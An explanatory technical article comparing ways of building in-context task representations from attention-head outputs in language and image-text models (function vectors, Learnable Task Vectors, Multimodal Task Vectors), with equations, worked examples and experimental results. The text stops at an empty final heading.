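# Choosing and weighting attention heads to represent a task

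## How attention heads can carry a task

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Each input-output example is a demonstration, and the input that still needs an answer is the query. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (Saglam, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives this prompt for antonyms: "vanish → appear, short → tall, increase →". A language model that has picked up the pattern continues with "decrease", even though no word in the prompt names the relation. Without the two demonstrations, the prompt would be just "increase →" (a zero-shot prompt), and a synonym or a French translation would be as good a continuation as the antonym. So by the time the model predicts the next word, its internal state must contain something that distinguishes this task from the others.

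Since 2023, researchers have traced much of a model's representation of a task to the outputs of its attention heads, small units that carry information from one part of the prompt to another. Their methods collect these outputs while the model processes demonstrations, combine them into a stored representation of the task, and insert it when the model receives a query without demonstrations. Some of this work aims to explain how a model represents a task it has just met, and some aims to save space in the prompt. Huang, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning*, list image-and-text models that use between 64 and 256 tokens per image and accept 8,192 tokens in all. At 256 tokens each, 32 images fill the prompt and leave no room for text. A stored representation takes up no room in the prompt. The two aims call for different tests,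 since a representation may replace demonstrations very well without being the one that the model itself forms.

### What an attention head computes

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words in text, patches in an image) and keeps one vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. The vector starts as an embedding of the token, and each layer adds its output to it. Within a layer, attention heads work in parallel to bring in information from other positions, while a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately. Any information about "short → tall" at the last position of the antonym prompt must therefore have arrived through an attention head. This is why Todd, Li and colleagues (2023),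 in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, searched only the heads for task information.

At position $i$ a head computes its output in three steps. It multiplies the residual-stream vector $x_k$ at each position it can attend to by a matrix $W_V$. It then averages the results with attention weights $A_{ik}$, which come from a comparison of position $i$ with position $k$ and sum to one:

$$r_i = \sum_k A_{ik} W_V x_k$$

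Last, the head multiplies $r_i$ by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the product to the residual stream. The vector $r_i$, the head's output before this projection, is short, often 64 or 128 numbers. The output after the projection, $a = W_O r_i$, has the full width of the residual stream. Authors use "head output" for either vector, which matters when they add outputs together.

The usual textbook account of attention does not look like a sum at all. It stacks the short vectors of all $J$ heads in a layer into one long vector and multiplies that by a single large matrix. But the large matrix splits into one block of columns per head, as Elhage and colleagues point out, and then

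$$[W_1 \; W_2 \; \cdots \; W_J]\begin{bmatrix} r_1 \\ r_2 \\ \vdots \\ r_J \end{bmatrix} = W_1 r_1 + W_2 r_2 + \cdots + W_J r_J$$

so the layer's attention output is exactly the sum of its projected head outputs. Write $a_{\ell j}$ for the projected output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ at the last token, $m_\ell$ for the MLP's output, and $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after the layer. Then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_{j} a_{\ell j}$$

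What follows relies on this equation, because it lets a researcher take out one term, average it over prompts, scale it or put it back elsewhere, and still have a vector of the right kind. But the equation describes only what a layer writes. Later layers respond nonlinearly to the total, so the effects of two heads on the model's answer may not add up even though their outputs do.

### One vector or many heads

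The simplest task representation is a single residual-stream vector, which doesn't require choosing heads. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) ran language models on demonstrations followed by a dummy query and copied the residual-stream vector at the final "→" after an intermediate layer. They then used it to replace the vector at the same place in a prompt that held only the real query. Across 18 simple tasks, this preserved around 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while the query alone reached 10 to 20 per cent.

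Such a vector combines everything the earlier layers have written, including the token's embedding, the MLP outputs and the outputs of many heads that may have nothing to do with the task. Todd and colleagues began with something similar, the average residual-stream vector over many antonym prompts. When they added it at layer 12 of GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters, the model gave the right antonym for 24.3 per cent of zero-shot queries. This suggested that the vector contained information about the task and that a vector with less unrelated content might work better. It is also unclear how abstract the contents of a single vector are. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations and acts like one representative demonstration, which would make it much less abstract than a general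 rule.

Building the representation from heads lets a researcher leave out the terms that do not help, and it gives some evidence about which components carried the task. However, the researcher then has to choose the heads.

### Values, weights and an injection rule

Every method of this kind involves choosing which values to store, how much weight to give each head, and how to put the stored values back.

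The values are nearly always mean head outputs. If $P_t$ is a set of prompts that demonstrate task $t$, the mean output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ is

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Averaging over prompts removes what is specific to one query or set of demonstrations and keeps what the prompts share, which includes the task but also the prompt template and any incidental regularity in the data. Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024) face the same problem in *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, where they score an image model's activations by how much they vary between tasks and how little within one. They warn that a high score may only reflect that segmentation masks have two colours and photographs have many. Because their model does not process images from left to right, they also cannot assume that the task is represented at the last token, so they keep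 means for other token positions as well. Averaging is optional, and *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) instead sums head outputs from a single prompt to study how that prompt's examples build up the representation.

The weights, $w_{\ell j}$, determine how much of each mean goes into the representation. A weight of zero leaves the head out.

Injection puts the stored outputs into a new forward pass in one of two ways. A method can add a vector to the residual stream, so that $h_\ell$ becomes $h_\ell + v$, which leaves everything the model would have computed at that layer in place. Or it can replace a head's current output $a_{\ell j}(p)$ with the stored mean. Since the outputs of a layer's heads are summed, replacement is equivalent to adding the difference $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} - a_{\ell j}(p)$ at that head's place in the network. It therefore removes the head's own output for the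 current prompt. A method that adds a vector must also choose its scale. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* searches over scale factors as well as layers, and for two of the Gemma 2 models the range extends to 30 times the original vector.

A method that replaces head outputs can store their means before or after the output projection, because the projection is linear and the projection of a mean equals the mean of the projections. A method that sums over heads has to project the outputs before adding them, since the unprojected vectors of different heads lie in unrelated spaces and only the projected ones share coordinates.

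Three methods fill the slots in different ways: the function vector (FV) of Todd and colleagues, the Learnable Task Vector (LTV) of Saglam and colleagues, and the Multimodal Task Vectors (MTV) of Huang and colleagues.

| Method | Values | Weights | Injection rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| FV | Mean head outputs after the projection | One for each head in a small chosen set, zero for all others | Add the sum over all chosen heads at a single layer |
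| LTV | Mean head outputs after the projection | A real number for every head | Add each layer's weighted sum at that layer |
| MTV | Mean head outputs before the projection, from many image-text examples | Zero or one for every head (a head mask) | Replace the outputs of the heads marked one |

FV and MTV both weight the model's heads with a list of zeros and ones. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) writes MTV this way, as an array of means with a binary mask of matching layers and heads. The two methods differ in how they choose the list and how they use it. FV pools heads from different layers into one vector and adds it at one point, which Todd and colleagues justify by saying that nearby layers share a vector space. MTV puts each mean back at the head it came from. So when one method beats another, the difference may come from any of the three slots.

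To test whether a stored representation carries a task, a researcher injects it into a prompt that does not itself convey the task. This can be a zero-shot prompt, which has no demonstrations, or a corrupted prompt, which keeps the demonstrations but shuffles their labels, as in "vanish → tall, short → appear, increase →". A corrupted prompt looks like an ordinary one but has no consistent relation between inputs and outputs, although the shuffled labels still show what kind of word to produce. On six tasks, counting only queries that GPT-J answers correctly with ten proper demonstrations, Todd and colleagues measured an accuracy of 39.1 per cent on corrupted prompts without injection, against 5.5 per cent on zero-shot prompts. Because the baselines differ so much, scores from the two settings should not be compared directly. Saglam and colleagues regard shuffling as unsuitable for numerical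 regression, where they instead block in-context learning with prompts longer than any the model saw in training.

### How large the choice is, and where the approaches part

GPT-J has 28 layers of 16 heads, or 448 in all. The small version of GPT-2 that Saglam and colleagues use for regression has 12 layers of 8 heads, or 96 in all. In this regression setting, the demonstrations pair numerical inputs with the values of an unknown function. MAE-VQGAN, the image model that Hojel and colleagues study, completes the missing quarter of a picture grid whose other quarters hold a demonstration and a query. It has 32 layers of 16 heads, which gives 512 heads and $2^{512}$ possible subsets, a number with 155 digits. The search space is even larger than this, because in an image model token positions must be chosen as well. An exhaustive search is impractical even if the size of the set is fixed in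 advance, since there are about $8 \times 10^{19}$ ways to pick ten of GPT-J's 448 heads.

Scoring heads one at a time reduces the work to 448 measurements. FV does this, ranking heads by their average indirect effect (AIE), the mean rise in the probability of the correct answer when a head's mean output replaces its own output on corrupted prompts. Hojel and colleagues object that single interventions miss what heads do in combination. If two heads carry the same information, each scores well alone and the ranking includes both, though the second adds little. If a later layer responds only when two heads write together, each scores near zero alone and the ranking excludes both. Their method and MTV instead search over whole sets of heads with REINFORCE, which samples sets and shifts probability towards those with low loss. How much this helps depends on how common such interactions are among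 the heads that matter, which can't be determined from the architecture alone.

How to weight the heads is a separate dispute. Saglam and colleagues argue that heads contribute to a task to different degrees, so a plain sum over a few of them is too crude and may discard many small contributions. This objection has some merit, but equal weights do not mean equal influence. Mean head outputs differ in length, and a plain sum preserves their relative sizes. Learned weights change these proportions, and a negative weight reverses a head's contribution. This can raise accuracy, but it can also move the representation further from anything the model computes when it processes demonstrations.

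An economical representation of a task does not necessarily explain how the model performs it. If injecting stored head outputs makes a model produce antonyms, those outputs are sufficient to push it towards the task. Saglam and colleagues go further and claim that their learned weights approximate those the model implicitly uses. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about such inferences. It ranks heads in language models once by average indirect effect and once by how stable their task information remains when the prompt format changes. The two rankings favour similar layers, but their top 20 heads barely overlap. This suggests that the heads that steer a model best are mostly different from those that represent the task in the same way across prompt formats.

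## The case for a few equally weighted heads

The function vector predates LTV and MTV and is the simplest of the three, requiring no training. Todd and colleagues choose its heads by causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through one intermediate part of a system. Here the cause is a set of proper demonstrations, the effect is a higher probability of the correct answer, and the intermediate part is a single attention head.

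### Scoring one head at a time

For each task, Todd and colleagues take 100 ten-demonstration prompts on which the model ranks the correct answer first, and compute each head's mean output $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ over them. They then make 25 corrupted prompts per task and record the probability the model assigns to the correct answer on each.

Next they run the same corrupted prompt again with one change. At the last token, head $j$ in layer $\ell$ outputs its stored mean in place of whatever it would have computed, and the rest of the network runs as usual. The rise in the probability of the correct answer is the head's causal indirect effect (CIE) on that prompt:

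$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the corrupted prompt, $y$ is the correct answer to its query, and $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the model's probability for $y$. On the prompt "vanish → tall, short → appear, increase →", $y$ is "decrease". These demonstrations don't show that the task is antonyms, so if "decrease" becomes more likely after the replacement, the stored output must have pushed the model towards it.

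An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.10 on a corrupted prompt. Replacing the output of head A with its mean raises this to 0.12, replacing B's raises it to 0.11, and replacing C's raises it to 0.25. The effects are then

$$\mathrm{CIE}(A) = 0.12 - 0.10 = 0.02$$
$$\mathrm{CIE}(B) = 0.11 - 0.10 = 0.01$$
$$\mathrm{CIE}(C) = 0.25 - 0.10 = 0.15$$

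and the ranking is C, A, B. A researcher who wanted one head would keep C, and one who wanted two would keep C and A.

A single prompt is a noisy guide, so the score that decides the ranking is an average, first over the corrupted prompts of each task and then over the set of tasks $T$:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \frac{1}{|\tilde P_t|} \sum_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t} \mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p)$$

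For GPT-J, $T$ contains 18 tasks. All of them are abstractive, meaning the answer does not appear in the prompt, and on each one the model does better with ten demonstrations than it would by always giving the most common label. With 448 heads and 25 corrupted prompts per task, ranking the heads takes 201,600 altered runs of the model, but a researcher has to do this only once per model. Faster approximations of the AIE are meant to reduce the computation.

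The heads with the highest AIE form the mediation set $\mathcal{A}$, and the function vector for task $t$ is the plain sum of their means:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

For a new task, the set stays the same and only the means have to be collected again.

In GPT-J, the ten heads of the mediation set are mostly in the early-middle layers. In GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model with 44 layers, the leading heads are between layers 10 and 20, while in the Llama 2 models they are closer to the middle. From the last token, GPT-J's ten heads attend mainly to the outputs of the demonstrations, such as "appear" and "tall" in the antonym prompt, which is plausible if the heads extract what the demonstrations have in common.

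Even the best single head raises the probability of the correct answer by at most about five percentage points. The highest AIE is about 0.053 in GPT-J, 0.047 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 0.037 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The case for the method therefore depends on the effect of adding the heads together.

### What the summed vector does

To test a function vector, Todd and colleagues add it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. They count an answer as correct if the model's most probable next token is the first token of the expected word. They include only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so the scores measure how much of its in-context ability the vector restores. Dropping this restriction changed the results very little. The table gives averages over six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation,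 country capitals, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | Heads in the model | Heads summed | Layer of injection | Corrupted prompts, without and with FV | Zero-shot prompts, without and with FV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 448 | 10 | 9 of 28 | 39.1%, 90.8% | 5.5%, 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 2,816 | 50 | 15 of 44 | 32.5%, 90.7% | 6.7%, 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 5,120 | 100 | 26 of 80 | 52.3%, 96.5% | 8.2%, 83.8% |

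The sum of ten chosen heads did much better than the average residual-stream vector from the same depth, which brought GPT-J to 79.5 per cent on corrupted prompts and only 9.5 per cent on zero-shot ones. Leaving out irrelevant content may not explain all of this gain. At least two of the ten heads are in later layers, 12 and 24, so the residual stream at layer 9 cannot contain their outputs. The comparison may also favour the function vector because layer 9 was chosen after function vectors were found to work well there. But even at layer 12, the residual-stream average scored only 24.3 per cent on antonyms, about half the function vector's score.

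With no demonstrations in the prompt (the zero-shot column), GPT-J plus the vector still fails on more than two-fifths of the queries that it can answer with ten demonstrations. On 34 further tasks, the zero-shot average was 46.1 per cent for GPT-J and 74.2 per cent for the largest Llama 2. Many of these tasks are extractive, such as picking the animal from a list of objects, but the heads were ranked using only abstractive tasks. The results are therefore good evidence that the set of heads is not tied to the tasks used to select it. In GPT-J, however, the vectors for synonyms, sentiment, lower-casing and matching athletes to sports had little effect.

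The vectors also worked in prompts quite unlike those they were taken from. Across 20 other prompt templates, they raised GPT-J's average zero-shot accuracy from 6.2 to 40.0 per cent, though results varied widely between templates. In ordinary prose, after a phrase such as 'The word "x", means', the model produced the antonym within five tokens in 55.2 per cent of cases with the antonym vector and 1.5 per cent without it.

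A sceptic might suppose that such a vector merely makes certain words more likely, or shifts a word's embedding in a fixed direction. Todd and colleagues have a neat argument against the fixed shift. Suppose that a constant offset $v$ turned every word's embedding into that of its antonym. For a pair of antonyms $w$ and $w'$,

$$w + v = w' \quad \text{and} \quad w' + v = w$$

and substituting one equation into the other gives $2v = 0$. The offset would have to be zero and the two words identical. Yet a single function vector makes the model give antonyms in both directions, so later layers must be doing something nonlinear with it. The effect of injection depth agrees with this, since function vectors lose nearly all their effect when added in the last layers.

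Replacing the original function vector with one constructed to favour the same 100 top output words reduced zero-shot accuracy from 48.2 to 4.8 per cent for antonyms, but only from 83.2 to 58.1 per cent for capitals. On some tasks, therefore, a good part of the vector's effect may come from promoting the right kind of word.

### Why its proponents prefer a plain sum

The method's main attraction is that it fits so little. Earlier researchers had built task representations by optimising them, whereas Todd and colleagues stress that function vectors already exist in the model and only need extracting. The vector is not optimised to produce correct answers, so its success cannot come from information that an optimiser put there. They did look at accuracy when choosing the number of heads and the injection layer, but these are only two numbers per model. The evidence is also causal at both stages.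 A head enters the set because changing its output changes the answer, and a second intervention tests the finished vector on different prompts.

Using one set for every task has a further benefit, which is that vectors for different tasks become comparable head by head. Todd and colleagues exploit this with tasks on lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They form a vector for "give the capital of the last country" from three others:

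$$v^{*}_{\text{last-capital}} = v_{\text{last-copy}} + v_{\text{first-capital}} - v_{\text{first-copy}}$$

In GPT-J the composed vector reached 60 per cent accuracy on zero-shot prompts, against 15 per cent for the vector extracted directly and 32 per cent for ten ordinary demonstrations. This striking gain was not consistent across models or tasks. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the composed vector for the same task reached only 37 per cent, against 73 per cent for the direct one, and in GPT-J the composition failed for translation into French.

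### Removing the heads

Injecting the outputs of the chosen heads can make a model perform a task. To test whether the model also needs those heads when it has real demonstrations, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) disabled them.

They compared the mediation set with a rival candidate, induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that came after it, so in the sequence "A B … A" it raises the probability of B as the next token. Many researchers had regarded this copying as the main mechanism of in-context learning. Todd and colleagues had already found that three of GPT-J's top ten heads also attend this way on sequences of repeated random tokens.

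Yin and Steinhardt used 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and the smallest Llama 2. They gave every head an AIE score from 26 tasks and an induction score from repeated random sequences, and took the top 2 per cent on each. The two sets shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. However, the scores are correlated. In most models, the heads with the highest AIE are at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Disabling many heads of one kind therefore disables some that partly belong to the other.

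The experiment had two versions. The first disabled between 1 and 20 per cent of a model's heads in order of one score or the other, replacing each head's output with its average across the task dataset. The second did the same but spared the top 2 per cent of heads on the other score. Both measured accuracy with ten demonstrations on 19 tasks not used in the scoring.

In the first version, disabling the heads with high AIE did more damage than disabling induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. In the second, disabling induction heads in models above a billion parameters did about as little harm as disabling random heads, while disabling high-AIE heads still hurt accuracy badly. In the smallest model, however, both kinds of head mattered about equally.

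This is the best independent support for the ranking, because it uses a different intervention on different tasks. But the ranking depends on how in-context learning is defined. Some earlier work measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and on that measure induction heads mattered more than high-AIE heads in the models above 345 million parameters. In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy starts to improve around step 1,000 of 143,000, when induction heads appear, while high-AIE heads appear only around step 16,000. Several of these high-AIE heads also begin as induction heads. So the mediation set may matter most in a finished model without having caused the first gains.

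The ablations show that a model performs worse without the top-ranked heads. That would be true whether the right weights for those heads were equal or very different, so the ablations don't test equal weighting either.

### The same procedure with images

In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to two models that take both images and text, OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. In the task, the model sees a picture and the name of one object in it, and has to name another object that has a particular relation to the first, such as being above it. Four demonstrations show which relation is meant. For the corrupted prompts, they arranged the answers in the four demonstrations so that above, below, left and right each appeared once, which favours no relation.

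As in the language models, a few heads in the intermediate layers had most of the effect. Accuracy rose with the number of heads in the sum, peaked at roughly six to twelve, and then declined as the number approached 50. This pattern fits the claim that a small set works better and needs less computation, at least when every head has a weight of one, because each weak head is then added at full strength.

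The gains were modest. On synthetic pictures of objects not used for extraction, OpenFlamingo scored 11 per cent with the function vector and 9.4 per cent with demonstrations. Qwen3-VL scored 23.3 and 21.3 per cent respectively. The vector could thus replace the demonstrations without taking up any of the prompt, but neither model was good at the task. In OpenFlamingo, vectors extracted from synthetic pictures also worked about as well on photographs as vectors extracted from photographs.

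Fu and colleagues depart from the original method by picking the top ten heads separately for each relation. Their results therefore support using small sets of mediating heads in multimodal models, but do not show that one set would work for every task.

### How demonstrations combine in the vector

Averaging over many prompts hides how the demonstrations in any one of them contribute. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* therefore asks whether the vector from a single prompt breaks down into one part per demonstration. To isolate demonstration $i$, the experimenters block attention so that the last token can read only from that demonstration and the query. The heads' summed output is then $v_i$. They fit weights $w_i$ so that

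$$v_{\text{prompt}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

with the same weights for a whole batch of prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the reconstructed and actual vectors had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 would mean the same direction), and the fit explained at least 87.5 per cent of the variance. Injecting the reconstruction into zero-shot prompts recovered most of the accuracy of the original.

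This fit was not guaranteed, even though a head's output is a weighted sum over positions. Attention weights depend on the whole prompt, so removing the other demonstrations could have changed them in ways that no fixed set of weights could match. However, when the experimenters ran a control that matched each vector with parts taken from other prompts for the same task, the cosine similarity often still reached 0.80 to 0.85. Much of the fit therefore reflects content that all prompts for a task share, and the particular demonstrations account for the rest. The fit was also looser in some trials with 20 demonstrations, where the cosine similarity fell as low as 0.846.

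The heads do not attend equally to all demonstrations. In a past-tense task, "let → let" is compatible with simple copying, while "make → made" is not. With ten demonstrations, three of them unambiguous, those three received 32 per cent of the heads' attention to the demonstrations when each demonstration was processed in isolation, and 61 per cent when the demonstrations could also attend to one another. This is what we would expect from heads that infer the task, and it suggests that the mediation set is more than a list of convenient places to intervene. The model itself weights demonstrations unequally through attention, whereas the researcher chooses to weight the heads equally.

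### Limits built into the score

The AIE measures each head's effect alone, while every other head still responds to a corrupted prompt, so it can miss pairs of heads that work only together. It also doesn't reliably predict how well the sum of the heads will work. Yin and Steinhardt found unusually low AIE scores in Llama 2 7B and the smallest Pythia model, yet function vectors restored most of the lost accuracy on corrupted prompts in both. They failed to do so only in Pythia 2.8B, whose scores were unremarkable.

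Averaging over tasks biases the selection towards heads that help on many of them. This suits a reusable set, but it could exclude a head that matters a great deal for one task. A head that raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.18 on one task and did nothing on the other 17 would have an AIE of just 0.01.

The score also doesn't measure everything that goes into the vector. Replacement adds only the difference $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} - a_{\ell j}(\tilde p)$, so any content that the head writes on both kinds of prompt cancels out and doesn't affect the score. But the function vector includes all of $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$, so it contains this shared content too. The amount may be considerable. Fu and colleagues report that OpenFlamingo's vectors for above, below, left and right have pairwise cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.96, so only a small part of each vector distinguishes one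 relation from another. In Qwen3-VL the similarities range from −0.02 to 0.56, so the problem is not universal.

The formula does not set a cutoff for the ranking. Todd and colleagues chose ten heads for GPT-J because accuracy on most tasks levelled off there, although some tasks continued to improve. They scaled the number roughly in proportion for larger models. That comes to around 2 or 3 per cent of all heads. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* uses 20 heads for both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, which is almost 10 per cent of the 208 heads in the first and 3 per cent of the 672 in the second.

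Whatever the cut-off, a head just above it gets a weight of one and a head just below it gets zero. In the invented example, a set of two would give A and C the same weight although C's effect is seven and a half times as large, and would drop B, whose effect is half of A's. It is hard to tell from the function vector results alone whether this matters in practice, but the plain sum can clearly be improved. Fu and colleagues started from the plain sum and adjusted the vector by gradient descent on a separate set of 1,000 images, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. On new objects, accuracy rose from 11 to 13.6 per cent in OpenFlamingo and from 23.3 to 72.2 per cent in Qwen3-VL. Gradient descent can move a vector in directions that no weighting of the ten heads could produce, so unequal weights alone might not have produced these gains. Still, the size of the gain in Qwen3-VL shows that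 the plain sum was far from the best vector to add at that layer.

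## The case for learning a weight for every head

Fu and colleagues improved their function vectors with gradient descent, which could change them in any direction. Saglam and colleagues use gradient descent only to learn how much each head's mean output contributes to their Learnable Task Vector (LTV). In GPT-J this means learning 448 numbers, one per head.

Saglam and colleagues object that the function vector gives its heads equal weight and leaves out 438 of GPT-J's heads, whose small contributions may add up. Fu and colleagues lost accuracy when they added many heads at full weight, but a method that can give a head a weight of 0.1, or a negative weight, would not necessarily lose accuracy.

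### One weighted sum per layer

For each layer $\ell$, LTV multiplies the mean output of every head by a learned weight and adds the results:

$$v_\ell = \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_{\ell j}\,\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

It then adds $v_\ell$ to the residual stream at that same layer, so that

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(a_{\ell j} + w_{\ell j}\,\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}\right)$$

LTV keeps each head's output for the current prompt and adds a multiple of that head's average output on prompts for the task.

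An invented example shows what unequal weights can do. Suppose that a layer has two heads and that the residual stream has two coordinates. The first coordinate pushes the model towards the task, while the second holds content that comes from the prompt template and gets in the way. Head A has the mean output $(2, 3)$ and head B has $(1, 3)$. The plain sum is

$$(2, 3) + (1, 3) = (3, 6)$$

and contains twice as much template as task. With weights of 3 and −3 the sum becomes

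$$3 \times (2, 3) - 3 \times (1, 3) = (3, 0)$$

which has as much task content as before and no template. Head B helps with the task when taken alone, yet its best weight here is negative, because it is useful for cancelling what A writes. No ranking of single heads could lead to this solution. Learned weights could thus cancel some of the shared content that a plain sum leaves in.

LTV mixes only heads from the same layer, whereas the function vector pools them across layers. A layer's attention output is a sum over its heads, and LTV adds the same heads' outputs to that sum in different proportions. Heads in different layers read different versions of the residual stream. If a late layer's mean output is added at an early layer, it passes through layers that never receive it in an ordinary run. Saglam and colleagues also see support for separate vectors in in-context vectors (ICV), an older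 method that takes the main direction of difference between activations at each layer. They attribute ICV's good results on word tasks to its separate vector for each layer.

Learning a weight for each head leaves much less freedom than learning the vector directly. In the small GPT-2 used for regression, the residual stream has 256 coordinates and each layer has 8 heads, so $v_\ell$ can vary in at most 8 independent directions, all determined by the heads' outputs on real demonstrations. LTV is therefore a compromise between extracting a representation from the model and learning one from scratch.

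### Training the weights

Throughout training the model's own parameters stay frozen. For a word task, each step starts by running 100 prompts with five proper demonstrations each and averaging the head outputs. The current weights turn these averages into one vector per layer. The model, with the vectors added, then receives a batch of corrupted prompts, again with five demonstrations each, and the loss is

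$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \tilde f(\tilde p_i)[y_i]$$

where $\tilde f(\tilde p_i)[y_i]$ is the probability that the model with the added vectors gives to the correct answer. A probability of 0.10 costs 2.30 and a probability of 0.25 costs 1.39, so gradient descent favours weights that make correct answers likely in spite of the misleading demonstrations.

By the chain rule, the gradient for a single weight is

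$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_{\ell j}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_\ell} \cdot \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The first factor is the direction in which a change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ would raise the loss fastest. Gradient descent increases a head's weight if the head's mean output points the opposite way. Because that direction depends on all the other weights, in this layer and elsewhere, the update accounts for what a head adds to the others. A ranking by average indirect effect does not. Gradient descent may still settle on weights that are only locally optimal.

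For regression, the loss is the squared error of the model's numerical prediction, and the training prompts contain more demonstrations than any prompt in the model's original training.

Saglam and colleagues report using 10,000 samples per task and batches of 256, with about 2,000 steps for regression and 120,000 for language, but their appendix gives 25,600 functions for regression and batches of 32 for language. The main text also says the learning rate was lower for language, while the appendix gives $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for every experiment. The optimiser, Adam, usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. At that rate, 2,000 steps could move a weight by roughly 0.1, but the weights start as random draws from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. Either the regression runs used a higher rate or their final weights were close to their random starting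 values, and anyone interpreting those weights needs to know which.

Training also takes a lot of computation. With batches of 32, a full run on a language task passes 132 prompts through the model at each of 120,000 steps, or nearly 16 million prompts for one task. Ranking heads for the function vector takes about an eightieth as many passes through the model, and the same ranking serves every task. Training stops early if the validation loss fails to improve for 50 steps, so some tasks may need much less. Even so, Saglam and colleagues acknowledge that the method can take a lot of time and data, and someone with 10,000 labelled samples could consider fine-tuning the model instead.

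### Regression beyond the trained length

For the regression experiments, Saglam and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on numbers. Each prompt lists inputs $x_i$, each with 20 coordinates, and the values $f(x_i)$ of an unknown function, and the model has to predict the value for a new input. The function is either linear, $f(x) = w^\top x$, sparse linear, with only three nonzero coefficients, or a two-layer neural network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs). Every prompt uses a new function, so the model can't succeed by memorising one.

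To switch off in-context learning without shuffling labels, they place the query at a position the model was not trained on. The model learns a separate vector for each position in the prompt. Its training prompts had at most 41 demonstrations for linear and sparse linear functions, and at most 101 for neural networks. The model also has position vectors for longer prompts, up to 101 and 201 demonstrations respectively, but these were never trained. The model's error rises when the query is at one of these untrained positions, and a vector that faithfully represents the function should bring the error back down.

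For linear functions, this separates a failure of the model from a lack of information. Twenty independent demonstrations without noise are enough to determine 20 coefficients, so if a model does well with 41 demonstrations but worse with 60, only the untrained positions can explain the drop. Saglam and colleagues left out decision trees, a fourth class in earlier work of this kind, because untrained positions barely affect performance on them.

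The error curves show the mean squared error at each prompt length, averaged over 256 functions. An LTV trained on prompts at or just above the old limit made little difference. Longer training prompts increased its effect, until the error on prompts beyond that limit was comparable to the unmodified model's best. Training on prompts of 56 demonstrations was enough to keep the error low up to 101 demonstrations for linear functions, and training on 126 was enough to keep it low up to 201 for neural networks. With noise added to the function values, the LTV needed training prompts of about 71 demonstrations to do as well as it had with 56 without noise. Inputs with a skewed distribution made its error less stable, but the mean stayed low.

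The function vector improved performance on linear regression somewhat, but much of that improvement disappeared when the values were noisy. In-context vectors made the unmodified model worse. Saglam and colleagues conclude from these results that representations designed for language do not carry over to other kinds of data.

They did try to improve the function vector's performance. They raised the number of heads from 10 to 35, added the vector at layers 6, 7 and 8 instead of at one layer, and placed dummy demonstrations of zeros at five points in the prompt. For in-context vectors, they tuned the scale. But 35 heads is more than a third of the model's 96, so this is no longer a test of a few well-chosen heads. It is also unclear how they ranked the heads. The average indirect effect is defined on the probability of a correct token, but this model outputs a number, and the list of adaptations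 does not include a substitute measure.

A more serious difficulty is that the over-long prompts still contain correct demonstrations, 41 or more of them at positions the model was trained on. LTV could lower the error by supplying the function, as its designers intend, or by offsetting the disturbance from an untrained position so that the model can read the function from the demonstrations as usual. The error curves would look the same in both cases. The training gives some support to the second explanation, because LTV's weights were fitted to over-long prompts and the function vector was not. In a 2024 workshop abstract, Saglam and colleagues presented LTV partly as a way to fix the model's failure on numerical tasks beyond trained lengths. In the 2025 paper, they say that length generalisation is not the goal.

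One could tell the explanations apart by adding the vector for one function to a prompt whose demonstrations come from another. If the vector stores its function, the model's predictions should move towards that function. The regression results do not include such a test, so they show that LTV makes over-long prompts usable again but not that it stores the function.

### Word tasks in GPT-J

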